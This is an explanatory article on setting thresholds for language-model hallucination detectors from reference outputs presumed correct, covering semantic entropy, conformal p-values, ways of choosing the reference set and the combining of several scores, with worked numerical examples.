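# Calibrating hallucination detectors on outputs assumed to be correct

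## What is being calibrated, and why correctness is assumed

A hallucination detector scores each output of a language model, and a higher score is meant to indicate that the output is more likely to be false. Using the detector requires choosing a threshold, the score at which it starts to flag outputs. Ideally, people would choose the threshold using outputs that someone has checked, but they often have few or none. They instead use a reference set, a collection of outputs that they treat as correct on grounds that range from good to almost nonexistent.

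Suppose a company's support chatbot has produced 10,000 answers, each with an uncertainty score, and nobody has verified any of them. The company wants staff to review the doubtful answers, so it must choose a score above which an answer counts as doubtful. With verified labels, it could count the correct answers above a threshold and the false answers below it, then adjust the threshold until it had the balance it wants. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, sets the threshold from such a labelled set, collected for the specific deployment. Without labels, the company can make neither count. But if it presumes that some pool of its answers is correct, it can count how many of those answers lie above a threshold, and can set the threshold so that, say, only one in ten does.

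### Hallucination and confabulation

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a common definition of "hallucination" as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided, and notes that the term has since come to cover a vast array of failures of faithfulness and fact. Accordingly, some studies of detectors count an answer as a hallucination when it is false, and others when the retrieved documents do not support it.

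Farquhar and colleagues single out one kind, which they call confabulation: an output that is both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", about a cancer drug. Under identical instructions a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. A misconception absorbed from the training data behaves differently, because it comes back the same each time. So do systematic failures of reasoning. (The term is not quite settled. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, uses "confabulation" for false statements that stray in meaning from the source text, whether or not a second sample would repeat them.)

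The distinction matters for calibration because many popular scores measure only variation among a model's answers. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). If the company's chatbot gives every customer the same wrong refund period, those answers will score as low as correct ones, and no threshold will separate the two.

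### Two kinds of score

Token entropy comes from a single pass of the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The entropy of that distribution is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) builds its detector on this quantity. If one token has probability 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, the entropy is about 0.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If four tokens have probability 0.25 each, it is about 1.39 nats.

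An answer has many tokens, so a detector has to summarize their entropies. Four tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.4 have a mean of about 0.43 and a maximum of 1.4. The mean mostly hides the one uncertain token, which may well be the invented name or date. Some detectors therefore use the maximum over a span of text, as one of the baselines in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) does. Villani and colleagues combine the mean with the maximum.

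Token entropy has a known weakness, which is that it mixes up uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues propose, works on meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the same question; they use ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model, or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, makes that judgement.
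3. Add up the probability in each group and compute the entropy over the groups. Where the model's probabilities are out of reach, a "discrete" variant simply uses the share of the sampled answers that falls in each group.

If ten answers to a clinical question fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning, the discrete form gives −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats. *LAAF* works through the same sum. Ten answers with one meaning give zero, and ten with ten meanings give 2.30. An entropy over exact strings would also be 2.30 if the ten answers were all worded differently, even if they all meant the same thing.

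The score describes the question more than any one answer. With a 7–2–1 split, the customer may have received one of the seven, which may be right, and that answer still gets a score of 0.80. The score also depends on how it is computed. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey-style account of such measures, reports that McCabe and colleagues showed this year that common estimates from samples are too low. A threshold can compensate for this kind of bias if the reference scores and the new scores are computed the same way, but not if it was set on ten-sample scores and is applied to five-sample scores.

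Disagreement between samples does not always mean error, either. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for a lunch recipe and answers once with a tomato soup and once with a quinoa salad. The two recipes contradict each other step by step, but neither contains a hallucination. The extra computation is another drawback. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group that developed the method, estimates that it takes roughly ten times the computation of simply answering the question.

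### Threshold, error rates and ranking

Two rates describe a detector with a set threshold. The false-alarm rate, F, or type-I error rate, is the share of correct outputs that it flags. The detection rate, D, or power, is the share of false outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. Calibration usually starts from a target false-alarm rate, alpha. The operator decides to tolerate false alarms on, for instance, 10% of correct outputs, and accepts the resulting detection rate.

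The company can't work out from F and D alone how many of its flags will be worth reading, because that also depends on how many answers are false. Suppose F is 10% and D is 57%. If 27% of the 10,000 answers are false, the detector flags 730 of the 7,300 correct answers and about 1,540 of the 2,700 false ones, so roughly two in three flags are right. If only 4% are false, the same rates produce 960 false alarms and about 230 catches, so about four in five flags are wrong.

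Researchers more often report a third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random false output scores higher than a random correct one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and an uninformative one gives 0.5. If three correct outputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and two false ones score 0.4 and 0.8, the false output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC depends only on how the outputs are ranked, not on the threshold. Multiplying all five scores by ten therefore leaves it unchanged, but a threshold of 0.45, which had flagged two outputs, now flags all five.

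*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) reports both AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which shows how much AUROC alone can hide. With the model Llama-2-13B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 85% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and a score based on word overlap between samples had an AUROC of 87% on the trivia set TriviaQA. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, semantic entropy detected 57% of the prompts labelled as producing hallucinations, while the word-overlap score detected 30% despite its higher AUROC.

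The AUROC of a score also varies a lot between settings. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning. Villani and colleagues tested semantic entropy on GPT-4o-mini with eight question sets and got values between 0.53 and 0.65. Calibration cannot make a weak score better at separating correct outputs from false ones. If both had the same distribution of scores, one could still hold false alarms at exactly 10%, but the detector would then catch only 10% of the false outputs.

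### Two senses of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature, and papers seldom specify which one they use. It can mean setting a threshold so that an error rate meets its target, or turning scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies. In the second sense, about 80% of all outputs given a hallucination probability of 0.8 should be hallucinations. Valentin and colleagues use the second sense and then threshold the resulting probability, so their pipeline contains both steps.

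A detector can be well calibrated in the second sense and still rank outputs poorly. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, the method with the best-calibrated probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.527. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, was 0.083 after its scores were corrected. This is possible because calibration does not require a detector to score outputs differently. If 27% of outputs are false, a detector that gives every output a 0.27 probability of being false is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish false outputs from true ones.

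The two senses also need different data. Correct outputs alone are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the probability that a flagged output is false also depends on how common false outputs are. In the company's two scenarios, F and D were identical, yet the chance that a flagged answer was false fell from about 68% to 19% as the share of false answers fell from 27% to 4%. That share can't be estimated from a set of only correct outputs, so the presumption of correctness applies mainly to the first sense, setting thresholds.

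### Why people assume correctness

The most obvious reason for assuming correctness is the cost of labeling. Villani and colleagues describe an ideal "oracle", a human expert or a judge model that labels each output, but note that it is "typically costly or unavailable during production". An expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need over 800 hours to label the company's 10,000 answers.

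Calibration does not require all 10,000. A sample would do, so a company that can pay for a few hundred careful labels needs the assumption less than the literature sometimes suggests. But Li and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 prompts and judged even that too few for strong theoretical guarantees. Getting 1,000 verified correct outputs means checking about 1,370 if 27% are false, and more than 4,500 if 78% are. The work may also have to be repeated for a new model or a new kind of question.

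Another reason to assume correctness is the expectation that most outputs are correct. The 27% error rate is the median that Villani and colleagues found across 80 pairings of a model with a question set, using a small judge model (GPT-4.1-nano) for the labels. The rate ranged from 4% in the easiest pairings to 78% in the hardest, which should worry anyone who relies on the assumption. It depends as much on the material as on the model. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the accompanying passages from their question sets because the models made too few errors to study when given them. When they had GPT-4 write biographies of little-documented people, 45 of 150 factual claims were wrong. In the set of GPT-3 biographies that Sinha used, 92% of the examples counted as hallucinated, so assuming correctness there would have been unreasonable.

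The strongest theoretical reason is that false outputs take too many forms to sample well. Li and colleagues guarantee a false-alarm rate but not a detection rate, because they treat the nature of false outputs as unknown. Valentin and colleagues expect real applications to produce new kinds of hallucination for which no public data exist. A detector trained on examples of errors has the same problem. The supervised baseline of Farquhar and colleagues, a classifier on the model's internal state, lost accuracy when the questions differed from those in its training data.

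Sinha instead set the threshold on false outputs, aiming to catch 95% of them. The scores measured how far an answer strays from the retrieved documents. On synthetic hallucinations, which Sinha made by swapping answers between questions, the threshold was 0.474 and the method caught 95.8% with no false alarms. On false answers that ChatGPT had written, the threshold was 0.060 and the method caught 94.5%, but it also flagged every correct answer. ChatGPT's errors had an average score of 0.332, so a detector calibrated on the swapped answers would probably have missed most of them. The score is partly at fault, since a judge model raised false alarms on only 7% of the same data, though it also caught fewer of the errors, 67%. Still, the false outputs that are easy to make were a poor guide to the ones a model produces by itself.

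### The two conditions

Setting a threshold on presumed-correct outputs does not require knowing what false outputs look like, but it depends on two conditions holding for the correct outputs.

The first assumption is that the reference outputs are correct. The contamination rate, e, is the share of them that is false, and the procedure in its pure form assumes e is zero. How close e is to zero depends on how the outputs were selected, which can range from requiring agreement with a known answer to no check at all.

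The other condition is that the reference outputs resemble the correct outputs the detector will score in use. Formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling a new correct output in among the reference outputs would not change their joint distribution. Suppose there are 999 reference outputs and one new correct output, with no tied scores. If all thousand are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any rank, so it has exactly a 10% chance of ranking in the top hundred. A rule that flags an output when it ranks there therefore has a 10% false-alarm rate, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Conformal p-values are calculated from this rank. This result doesn't depend on the false outputs, so it doesn't guarantee how many of them the detector will catch.

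Either condition can fail while the other holds. The company's reference answers might all be true and still be misleading if they came from questions about opening hours but the detector is used on questions about refunds, where correct answers are longer and tend to score higher.

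## How the presumed-correct outputs are chosen

The support company could build its reference set in at least five ways. It could compare the chatbot's answers with answers already on file, have a person or another model grade them, keep the ones that score highest on some quality measure, keep the ones that repeated samples agree on, or keep everything and hope errors are rare.

Each rule can include a false output or exclude a correct one, and the two mistakes usually move the threshold in opposite directions. Most false outputs have higher scores than correct ones, so including them raises the threshold, and the detector then flags fewer outputs, both false and correct. Excluding correct outputs does harm mainly when they have high scores, as answers to difficult questions tend to. The threshold is then too low, and the detector flags more correct answers than the operator agreed to.

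### Matching a stored answer

Public question sets include an answer to each question, so the easiest way to check a model's answer is to compare it with the stored one. An exact comparison would reject "It's Paris" when the stored answer is "Paris", so researchers often measure overlap instead. Li and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is usually calculated as 2L / (m + n). It ranges from 0 for texts with no word in common to 1 for identical texts.

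Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3. For the earlier question about the cancer drug Sotorasib, the stored answer is "KRAS G12C". The wrong answer "KRAS G12D" shares one of its two words with the stored answer, so it scores 2 / 4 = 0.5 and passes. The right answer "Sotorasib targets the G12C mutant of the KRAS protein" contains both words but in reverse order, so only one of them counts, and it fails with a score of 2 / 11 = 0.18.

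A correct answer can fail just because it is longer than the stored one. If the stored answer is "Paris", then "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2 / 7 = 0.29, just under the cut-off. When the stored answer is long, a false answer can score well by matching every word except the one that matters. For example, "Refunds take 14 days" scores 0.75 against "Refunds take 30 days". A stricter cut-off doesn't solve this. At 0.5, which Villani and colleagues use for a second set of labels, "KRAS G12D" still passes, while "The answer is Paris" now fails.

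Li and colleagues sample 20 answers per question rather than one and keep the prompt only if at least 18 pass, so their reference set consists of prompts on which the model is nearly always right. This keeps out lucky guesses very well, but it also excludes many prompts on which the model is usually right. If each sample passes independently with probability 0.9, the prompt is kept 68% of the time. At 0.8, that falls to 21%. A prompt with 17 passes is classed as hallucinating, even though a user asking that question would probably have received a correct answer.

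Most of the questions in their experiments did not pass. They used 7,983 questions from CoQA and 9,960 from TriviaQA, and between 2,500 and 3,700 passed in each case, which is somewhere between 25% and 46%. On GSM8K, a test set of 1,319 mathematics problems, their figures imply that 227 prompts (17%) passed for a small Qwen model tuned for mathematics and 453 (34%) for Llama-3.2-3B.

Even this strict rule can admit a confabulation. If a model answers the Sotorasib question sometimes with "KRAS G12C" and sometimes with "KRAS G12D", every sample scores at least 0.5, so the prompt passes with 20 out of 20 regardless of how often each answer appears. The reference set would then include the standard example of a confabulation as a correct output with high semantic entropy.

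Allowing two failures can also weaken detection. On the mathematics sets, the score based on word overlap between samples detected none of the hallucinating prompts at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the allowance, since more than a tenth of the admitted prompts may contain at least one wrong answer. They compute the score on distinct answers only, so two wrong answers out of 20 can affect it as much as ten. To flag only a tenth of the admitted prompts, the threshold then has to leave prompts with real disagreement unflagged too.

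On another dataset, FactCHD, overlap scores were so low that Li and colleagues struggled to collect enough passing prompts. They suggest using a judge model instead of overlap scores.

### Grading by a person or a judge model

In Villani and colleagues' method, the "oracle" mentioned earlier grades the outputs. They discard the outputs that fail and pool the token entropies of the rest into a reference distribution. The oracle can apply any definition of hallucination. For example, a bank that cares whether its documents support an answer and a quiz site that cares whether the answer is true could run the same detector with different oracles.

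The experiments used a language model as the grader. The main text names GPT-4.1-nano, but an appendix adds that GPT-5.4 graded the models that the team accessed through an API, which account for 32 of the 80 experiments. GPT-4.1-nano was one of those models and would otherwise have graded its own answers. The prompt tells the grader to be lenient about formatting and strict about facts. The grader returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason, but only the verdict determines the label, so a low-confidence "correct" counts as much as a high-confidence one. An operator with enough outputs could keep only those graded correct with high confidence, at the risk of keeping mostly easy questions.

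The prompt also contains the stored answer, so the judge in these experiments replaces ROUGE-L but still depends on knowing the right answer. It should do better than ROUGE-L on the examples above, because a capable model can tell G12C from G12D and can recognise "Paris" at the end of a sentence. (The discussion of test labels returns to how often judges and matching rules err.) These experiments cannot show how well a judge would do for the support company, which has no stored answers.

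Without a reference answer, a judge model has to rely on what it learned in training. It may have learned the same misconceptions as the chatbot from much the same text, in which case it will pass the errors that the chatbot makes most consistently. Its training data won't include private facts such as the company's refund period, so it may accept any plausible number of days. The company could put its policy page into the prompt, but the judge would then check only whether the page supports the answer, so an outdated page would let outdated answers through.

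A human grader also needs a source but can look for one. Human grading costs much more, though. An expert would need at least 800 hours to grade the company's 10,000 answers, whereas the judge would need 500 calls at the 20 items per call that Villani and colleagues use.

### A quality score on held-out outputs

Machine translation researchers dealt with hallucinations before chatbots were common, and some selected their reference outputs with an automatic quality score. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) studies translations that are detached from the source sentence. In one example, a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and taking a deep breath was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

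Their detector relies on cross-attention, the weights a translation model gives each source word as it writes each word of the translation. Averaging these weights over the whole translation gives every source word a share, and the shares add up to 1. In hallucinations, a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation, often receive much of the total weight.

The version of the detector called Wass-to-Data compares these shares with those of good translations. To prepare it, Guerreiro and colleagues run the model on held-out German sentences and keep the 250,000 samples with the highest score on COMET, a learned metric that grades a translation with the help of a human one. They store the attention shares for each. A new sentence then goes through four steps:

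1. Translate the sentence and compute its attention shares.
2. Pick out the stored shares whose translations are within 10% of the new one's length. If there are more than 1,000, draw 1,000 at random.
3. Compute the Wasserstein-1 distance between the new shares and each of the stored ones. This is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work means the amount moved times the number of positions it moves.
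4. Average the four smallest distances. The result is the detector score.

Suppose a sentence has three source words with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a stored translation has shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Moving 0.2 from the first word by one position and another 0.2 by two positions turns the first set of shares into the second, so the distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6.

The score uses only the four nearest neighbours, so a new translation looks normal if four stored ones resemble it. Four hallucinations of one kind among the 1,000 stored translations, only 0.4% of the set, could be enough to make the detector miss the next one of that kind. Four unrelated hallucinations would impair detection much less.

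Guerreiro and colleagues also varied the reference set. In one variant, they dropped the quality filter. In another, they replaced the model's own translations with human ones. They fed these through the model word by word, as if it had written them, and recorded its attention. The table below shows the results on 3,415 human-annotated translations. The last column gives the share of non-hallucinated translations that the detector flags when it catches 90% of the hallucinations, so lower is better.

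| Reference set | AUROC (%) | False alarms at 90% detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model translations with the highest COMET scores | 84.20 | 48.15 |
| Model translations of any quality | 83.27 | 50.08 |
| Human translations | 83.95 | 50.26 |
| Model translations drawn without matching length | 80.65 | 57.06 |
| None (comparison with equal shares for all source words) | 80.37 | 72.22 |

The human translations were as sure to be correct as reference outputs in this field can be, but they worked no better than the model's own translations. Removing the quality filter lowered AUROC by about one point, while removing the length match lowered it by three and a half. For this detector, the reference outputs' similarity to the new output mattered more than their quality.

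A chatbot's operator may still need the filter, because hallucinations of this kind are rare in translation. Guerreiro and colleagues assume a rate below 2% for another of their thresholds, in line with earlier reports. They also define hallucination narrowly. Of the annotated translations, 294 were hallucinations and another 1,073 were incorrect in ways the detector was not meant to catch. An unfiltered reference set therefore probably contained many poor translations but few hallucinations, which is a much milder test than a set of chatbot answers in which a quarter are false.

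COMET also needs a human translation of each sentence, so this selection rule, like the first two, depended on stored answers. A related model, CometKiwi, estimates quality from the source and the translation alone. Guerreiro and colleagues tested it as a hallucination detector and found that, to catch 90% of the hallucinations, it had to flag 54% of the other translations. Cleaning a reference set to that standard would therefore discard more than half of the acceptable translations. With millions of sentences to choose from, enough would remain, but they are unlikely to be a fair sample, because the filter would probably remove correct translations of awkward sentences first.

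A chatbot's operator could use a general score of answer quality in the same way. But a false answer could also score highly, since an answer that gives the wrong refund period can still be clear, polite and complete.

### Agreement among samples or models

A company with no stored answers and no judge it trusts could ask its chatbot the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and keep the largest group if it contains at least eight answers. The majority answer is then presumed correct. Li and colleagues' rule also involves agreement among answers, since 18 answers that all match the stored one will mostly match each other. But this company has no stored answer to check the majority against.

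Li and colleagues' results for semantic entropy give some idea of how well such a filter would work, because low semantic entropy means that the sampled answers agree. They set the threshold so that 90% of the prompts labelled correct fell below it. Depending on the model, between 43% and 49% of the hallucinating prompts also fell below it on CoQA, and between 13% and 24% on TriviaQA. If 27% of the company's answers were false and the same rates held, keeping only the low-entropy answers would leave a reference set that was 15% to 17% false at the CoQA rates and 5% to 9% false at the TriviaQA rates. These estimates are probably too low, because Li and colleagues labelled a prompt correct only if nearly all its samples passed, which makes their correct prompts unusually consistent.

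The errors that remain are mostly repeated ones, like the wrong refund period that the chatbot gives every customer. A detector that measures variation gives these errors low scores, so they lower the threshold slightly, and their scores can never be used to spot a problem with the set.

The agreement rule also discards correct answers when a question has many good ones. The tomato soup and the quinoa salad would go into different groups, and the recipe question would fail although neither answer was false. Questions that the chatbot gets right six times out of ten would also fail, and their correct answers would be lost. If the detector measures disagreement, the rule removes precisely the correct outputs that have high scores. This bias affects how well the reference set represents the outputs in use.

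Asking several models instead of one model several times should help with errors that only one model makes, but how much it helps depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose two models are each wrong on 27% of questions, independently of each other, and give the same false answer one time in ten when both are wrong. They then agree on the right answer for 53% of questions and on a false one for 0.7%, so about 1.4% of the agreed answers in a reference set would be false. Now suppose the models have the same overall error rate, but shared misconceptions lead them to the same false answer on 10% of all questions, and they are independent on the rest. About 15% of the agreed answers would then be false, which is no better than the less favourable estimates for one model's repeated samples. Models trained on overlapping text are likely to share some misconceptions,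 and the company can't tell how many from agreement alone.

### No filter at all

The last option is to put every output into the reference set. Villani and colleagues offer this as the unsupervised version of their method, for cases where hallucinations are rare and labels are unavailable. This keeps all the correct outputs and makes the set fully representative of the outputs in use, but it also includes all the false ones.

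An unfiltered set contains a share e of false outputs and a share 1 − e of correct ones. The fraction of the whole set that scores below any given value differs from the same fraction for correct outputs by at most e, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the set grows. Sampling error aside, if 4% of outputs are false, the reference distribution is off by at most four percentage points at any value. If 27% are false, it may be off by as much as 27 points, and at 78% the guarantee is close to useless.

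Those are the lowest, median and highest hallucination rates from the paper's experiments, which covered ten models and eight question sets, with 500 answers for most pairings. An unfiltered set of 500 answers would contain about 20 false ones at the lowest rate, which occurred on TriviaQA and CoQA, and 390 at the highest, which occurred on SVAMP and NQ-Open.

So the assumption that errors are rare was reasonable at one end of the range but plainly wrong at the other, and in half of the pairings more than a quarter of the answers were false. The type of material doesn't reliably predict the error rate either. One might expect trouble with NQ-Open, which consists of real search queries, but less so with SVAMP, which consists of short arithmetic word problems. The models ranged from Falcon-7B and Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Newer models would probably do better on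 the same questions, but a company's customers ask different ones. Any mistakes the judges made also affect the error rates.

In practice, including false answers did less damage than the guarantee allows for, at least by one measure. The detector's median AUROC was 0.653 with or without the judge's filter, probably because false and correct answers had similar token entropies. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions had a median of 0.10 across the experiments. If false answers contributed tokens in proportion to their number, mixing in 27% false answers would shift the reference distribution by about 0.27 × 0.10, or less than three percentage points. The same small gap helps explain why the AUROC was only 0.653. Since AUROC does not depend on the threshold, the unchanged AUROC does not show that a threshold set on unfiltered outputs would keep false alarms at their target.

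A company considering this option can estimate its rate of false answers by checking a random sample. If 27 of 100 sampled answers are false, the true rate is probably between 18% and 36%. At five minutes an answer, the check takes a little over eight hours. That is enough to judge whether false answers are rare, though not to identify which of the unchecked answers are false.

The table compares the five rules. The directions in the last column are inferred from the outputs each rule admits and excludes, and a particular deployment could differ.

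| Rule | Main cost | False outputs it lets in | Correct outputs it loses | Likely error in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a stored answer, 18 of 20 samples | Stored answers and 20 samples per question | Near misses that share most words with the stored answer | Long or reworded answers, and questions the model gets right only most of the time | Too low, unless near misses are common |
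| Person or judge model | Expert time, or model calls plus a source to check against | Plausible errors, especially ones the judge shares | Unusual answers that a strict judge rejects | Too high with a lenient judge, too low with a strict one |
| Top quality scores | A scoring model, and for COMET a human translation of each sentence | Well-written errors | Correct outputs on awkward inputs | Too low |
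| Agreement | Several samples or several models per question | Errors that repeat | Answers to open or difficult questions | Too low |
| No filter | None | All of them | None | Too high, and more so as errors become common |

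## From reference scores to a threshold

The company can get a threshold from its reference set mostly by counting. Suppose the set has 99 answers, and a new answer scores higher than all but three of them. Few correct answers would score that high, and the conformal p-value measures what fraction would.

### The conformal p-value

For a new output and n reference scores, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

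*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula for outliers of any kind, but reverses the direction because low scores are suspicious in its setting. The company's new answer has p = (1 + 3) / 100 = 0.04. The company flags an output when p is at most alpha, so it flags this answer at a 5% target but not at a 2% target.

The ranking argument from the first section shows why the rule keeps false alarms at or below alpha. If no scores are tied, a correct answer that is exchangeable with the 99 references is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The top rank gives p = 0.01, the next gives 0.02, and so on until the bottom rank gives 1. Five of these values are at most 0.05, so a correct answer has exactly a 5% chance of being flagged. For other values of n, the chance is (n + 1) × alpha, rounded down to a whole number and divided by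 n + 1, which never exceeds alpha. Ties can only raise p, which makes a flag less likely.

The company doesn't have to compute a p-value for every answer. With 99 references, p is at most 0.05 exactly when no more than four of them score at least as high as the new answer, so the threshold is the fifth-highest reference score.

The formula adds one to count the new output itself. One correct answer in a hundred scores above all 99 references by chance. Without the added one, any answer scoring that high would have a p-value of zero, and the company would flag it even at a target of 0.1%.

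For the same reason, a small reference set cannot support a strict target. With 40 references, the lowest possible p-value is 1/41, or 2.4%, so the detector can meet a 2% target only by never flagging an output, however extreme its score. Flagging anything at 2% requires at least 49 references, which make the lowest possible p-value 1/50. Forty references are enough for a 5% target, where the threshold is the second-highest reference score and the false-alarm rate is 2/41, or 4.9%.

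The chance that an answer is correct depends not only on its p-value but also on how common false answers are and how they score, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean a 4% chance of being correct. A high p-value does not show that an answer is correct either. The chatbot gives the same wrong refund period every time, so that answer would have a high p-value under any measure of variation.

### An average guarantee and a guarantee for one set

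The 5% in this guarantee is an average over all the reference sets the company might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that this offers little assurance to a company that pays for one clean data set and relies on it for every later decision. If the highest scores among its 99 answers happened to be unusually low, its threshold is too low, and more than 5% of correct answers will trigger false alarms until it recalibrates.

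If the reference scores are independent and have no ties, the actual false-alarm rate for a given reference set follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Its parameters are k and n + 1 − k, where k is (n + 1) × alpha, rounded down. For 99 references and a 5% target, the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of such sets have a rate above 5%, and nearly one in ten has a rate above 8%. With 999 references, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

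Strict targets need larger reference sets because the threshold then depends on only a few of the highest scores. Bates and colleagues show that with 1,600 references and a 10% target, the actual rate is very unlikely to exceed 12%. With a 1% target and the same number of references, it is quite possible for the actual rate to exceed 1.5%.

A company that wants assurance about its own reference set can set a stricter threshold. With 99 references, a threshold at the third-highest score keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% in 88% of sets, and one at the second-highest score does so in 96%. A stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate, since the second-highest score gives an average false-alarm rate of only 2%. Bates and colleagues also construct corrected p-values that are valid at every target false-alarm rate at once, at a confidence level the user chooses. For 1,000 references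 and 90% confidence, their correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

### A running example

The reference scores determine the false-alarm rate, but the detection rate depends on how false outputs score, which the company doesn't know. As an example in which both distributions are known, suppose the scores of correct and false outputs are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The target false-alarm rate is 5%.

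With unlimited correct references, the threshold is 1.645, the value that 5% of correct outputs exceed. It lies 0.355 standard deviations below the mean score of false outputs, so 63.9% of false outputs score above it. A 1% target would raise the threshold to 2.326 and reduce the detection rate to 37%, while a 10% target would lower the threshold to 1.282 and increase the detection rate to 76%. The AUROC is 0.92 in all three cases.

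If 27% of the company's 10,000 answers were false and its scores behaved this way, the 5% target would result in 365 false alarms and about 1,725 correctly flagged false answers, leaving about 975 false answers unflagged.

With only 99 references, the threshold varies from one reference set to another. Four in five sets would give a false-alarm rate between 2.5% and 8%, with a corresponding detection rate between about 52% and 72%.

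The company might prefer to limit the share of its flags that fall on correct answers. Bates and colleagues show that conformal p-values can control this share too, again on average, with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The company sorts the p-values of all 10,000 answers, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most alpha × j / 10,000, and flags the answers with the j smallest p-values. At a target of 10%, it would flag about 1,140 answers in this example, of which about 83 (7.3%) would be correct. This share is below the target because only 73% of the 10,000 answers are correct. The procedure would catch 39% of the false answers.

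### Combining several scores

Li and colleagues combine several scores for each output instead of using just one, because they found that each score they tried did badly with some models or question sets. They adapted their method from *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022), which presents a way to detect inputs on which a machine-learning model cannot be trusted.

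Adding the scores together can fail completely. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two scores that are independent and normal with mean 0 for ordinary inputs. If a bad input raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1 on average, the sum has the same distribution as before, and a test on the sum detects no more than random flagging would. If the bad input raises both scores by 1 instead, the sum works better than separate tests. Flagging an output whenever any of its p-values is at most alpha produces too many false alarms. With four independent scores and a 10% target, it would flag 34% of correct outputs.

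Li and colleagues' procedure lowers the limits to allow for the number of scores, K:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each score, using the same reference set.
2. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the j-th smallest with alpha × j / (K(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).
4. Flag the output if any p-value is at or below its limit.

For K = 4, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is 2.083. With alpha = 10% and ε = 0.2, the denominator is 4 × 1.2 × 2.083 = 10, so the four limits are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Suppose an answer has p-values of 1.6%, 2.4%, 2.8% and 35%. The first two are above their limits, but the third is below 3%, so the procedure flags the answer. None of the scores is extreme enough to flag the answer on its own. If the third p-value were 5% instead, the answer would pass.

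The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence among the scores, which all describe the same output. The factor 1 + ε turns the average guarantee into one for the particular reference set. Together they make the procedure cautious. If the four scores ranked outputs identically, their p-values would be equal and the procedure would flag an output whenever they were at most 4%. If the scores were independent, the false-alarm rate would also be 4%, less than half the 10% target. The remaining 6 percentage points allow for less favorable forms of dependence and unlucky reference sets.

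Magesh and colleagues derive how many references the stronger guarantee needs. With four scores, a 10% target and 1,000 references, their condition gives no guarantee for ε = 0.2. For ε = 1, the limits shrink to 0.6%, 1.2%, 1.8% and 2.4%, and the condition guarantees the target for about 68% of reference sets. Raising that share to 90% takes roughly 1,700 references. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller set may still meet the target. In their tests on image classifiers, which used 5,000 references, they measured false-alarm rates within the limit in every setting.

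The table gives Li and colleagues' results from the latest version of their paper, published in the Findings of ACL 2026. They chose prompts for the reference set using the 18-of-20 rule, but relaxed it to 16 for HaluEval (10,000 questions) and 14 for GSM8K. The four models in the first three rows are Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-v2-Lite. Detection rates are at a 10% false alarm rate, and the "best single score" is the best of seven scores for each model.

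| Questions and models | Detection, combined | Detection, best single score | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, four models | 72–77% | 69–72% | 89–91% |
| CoQA, four models | 74–76% | 72–75% | 90–92% |
| TriviaQA, four models | 86–90% | 85–89% | 94–96% |
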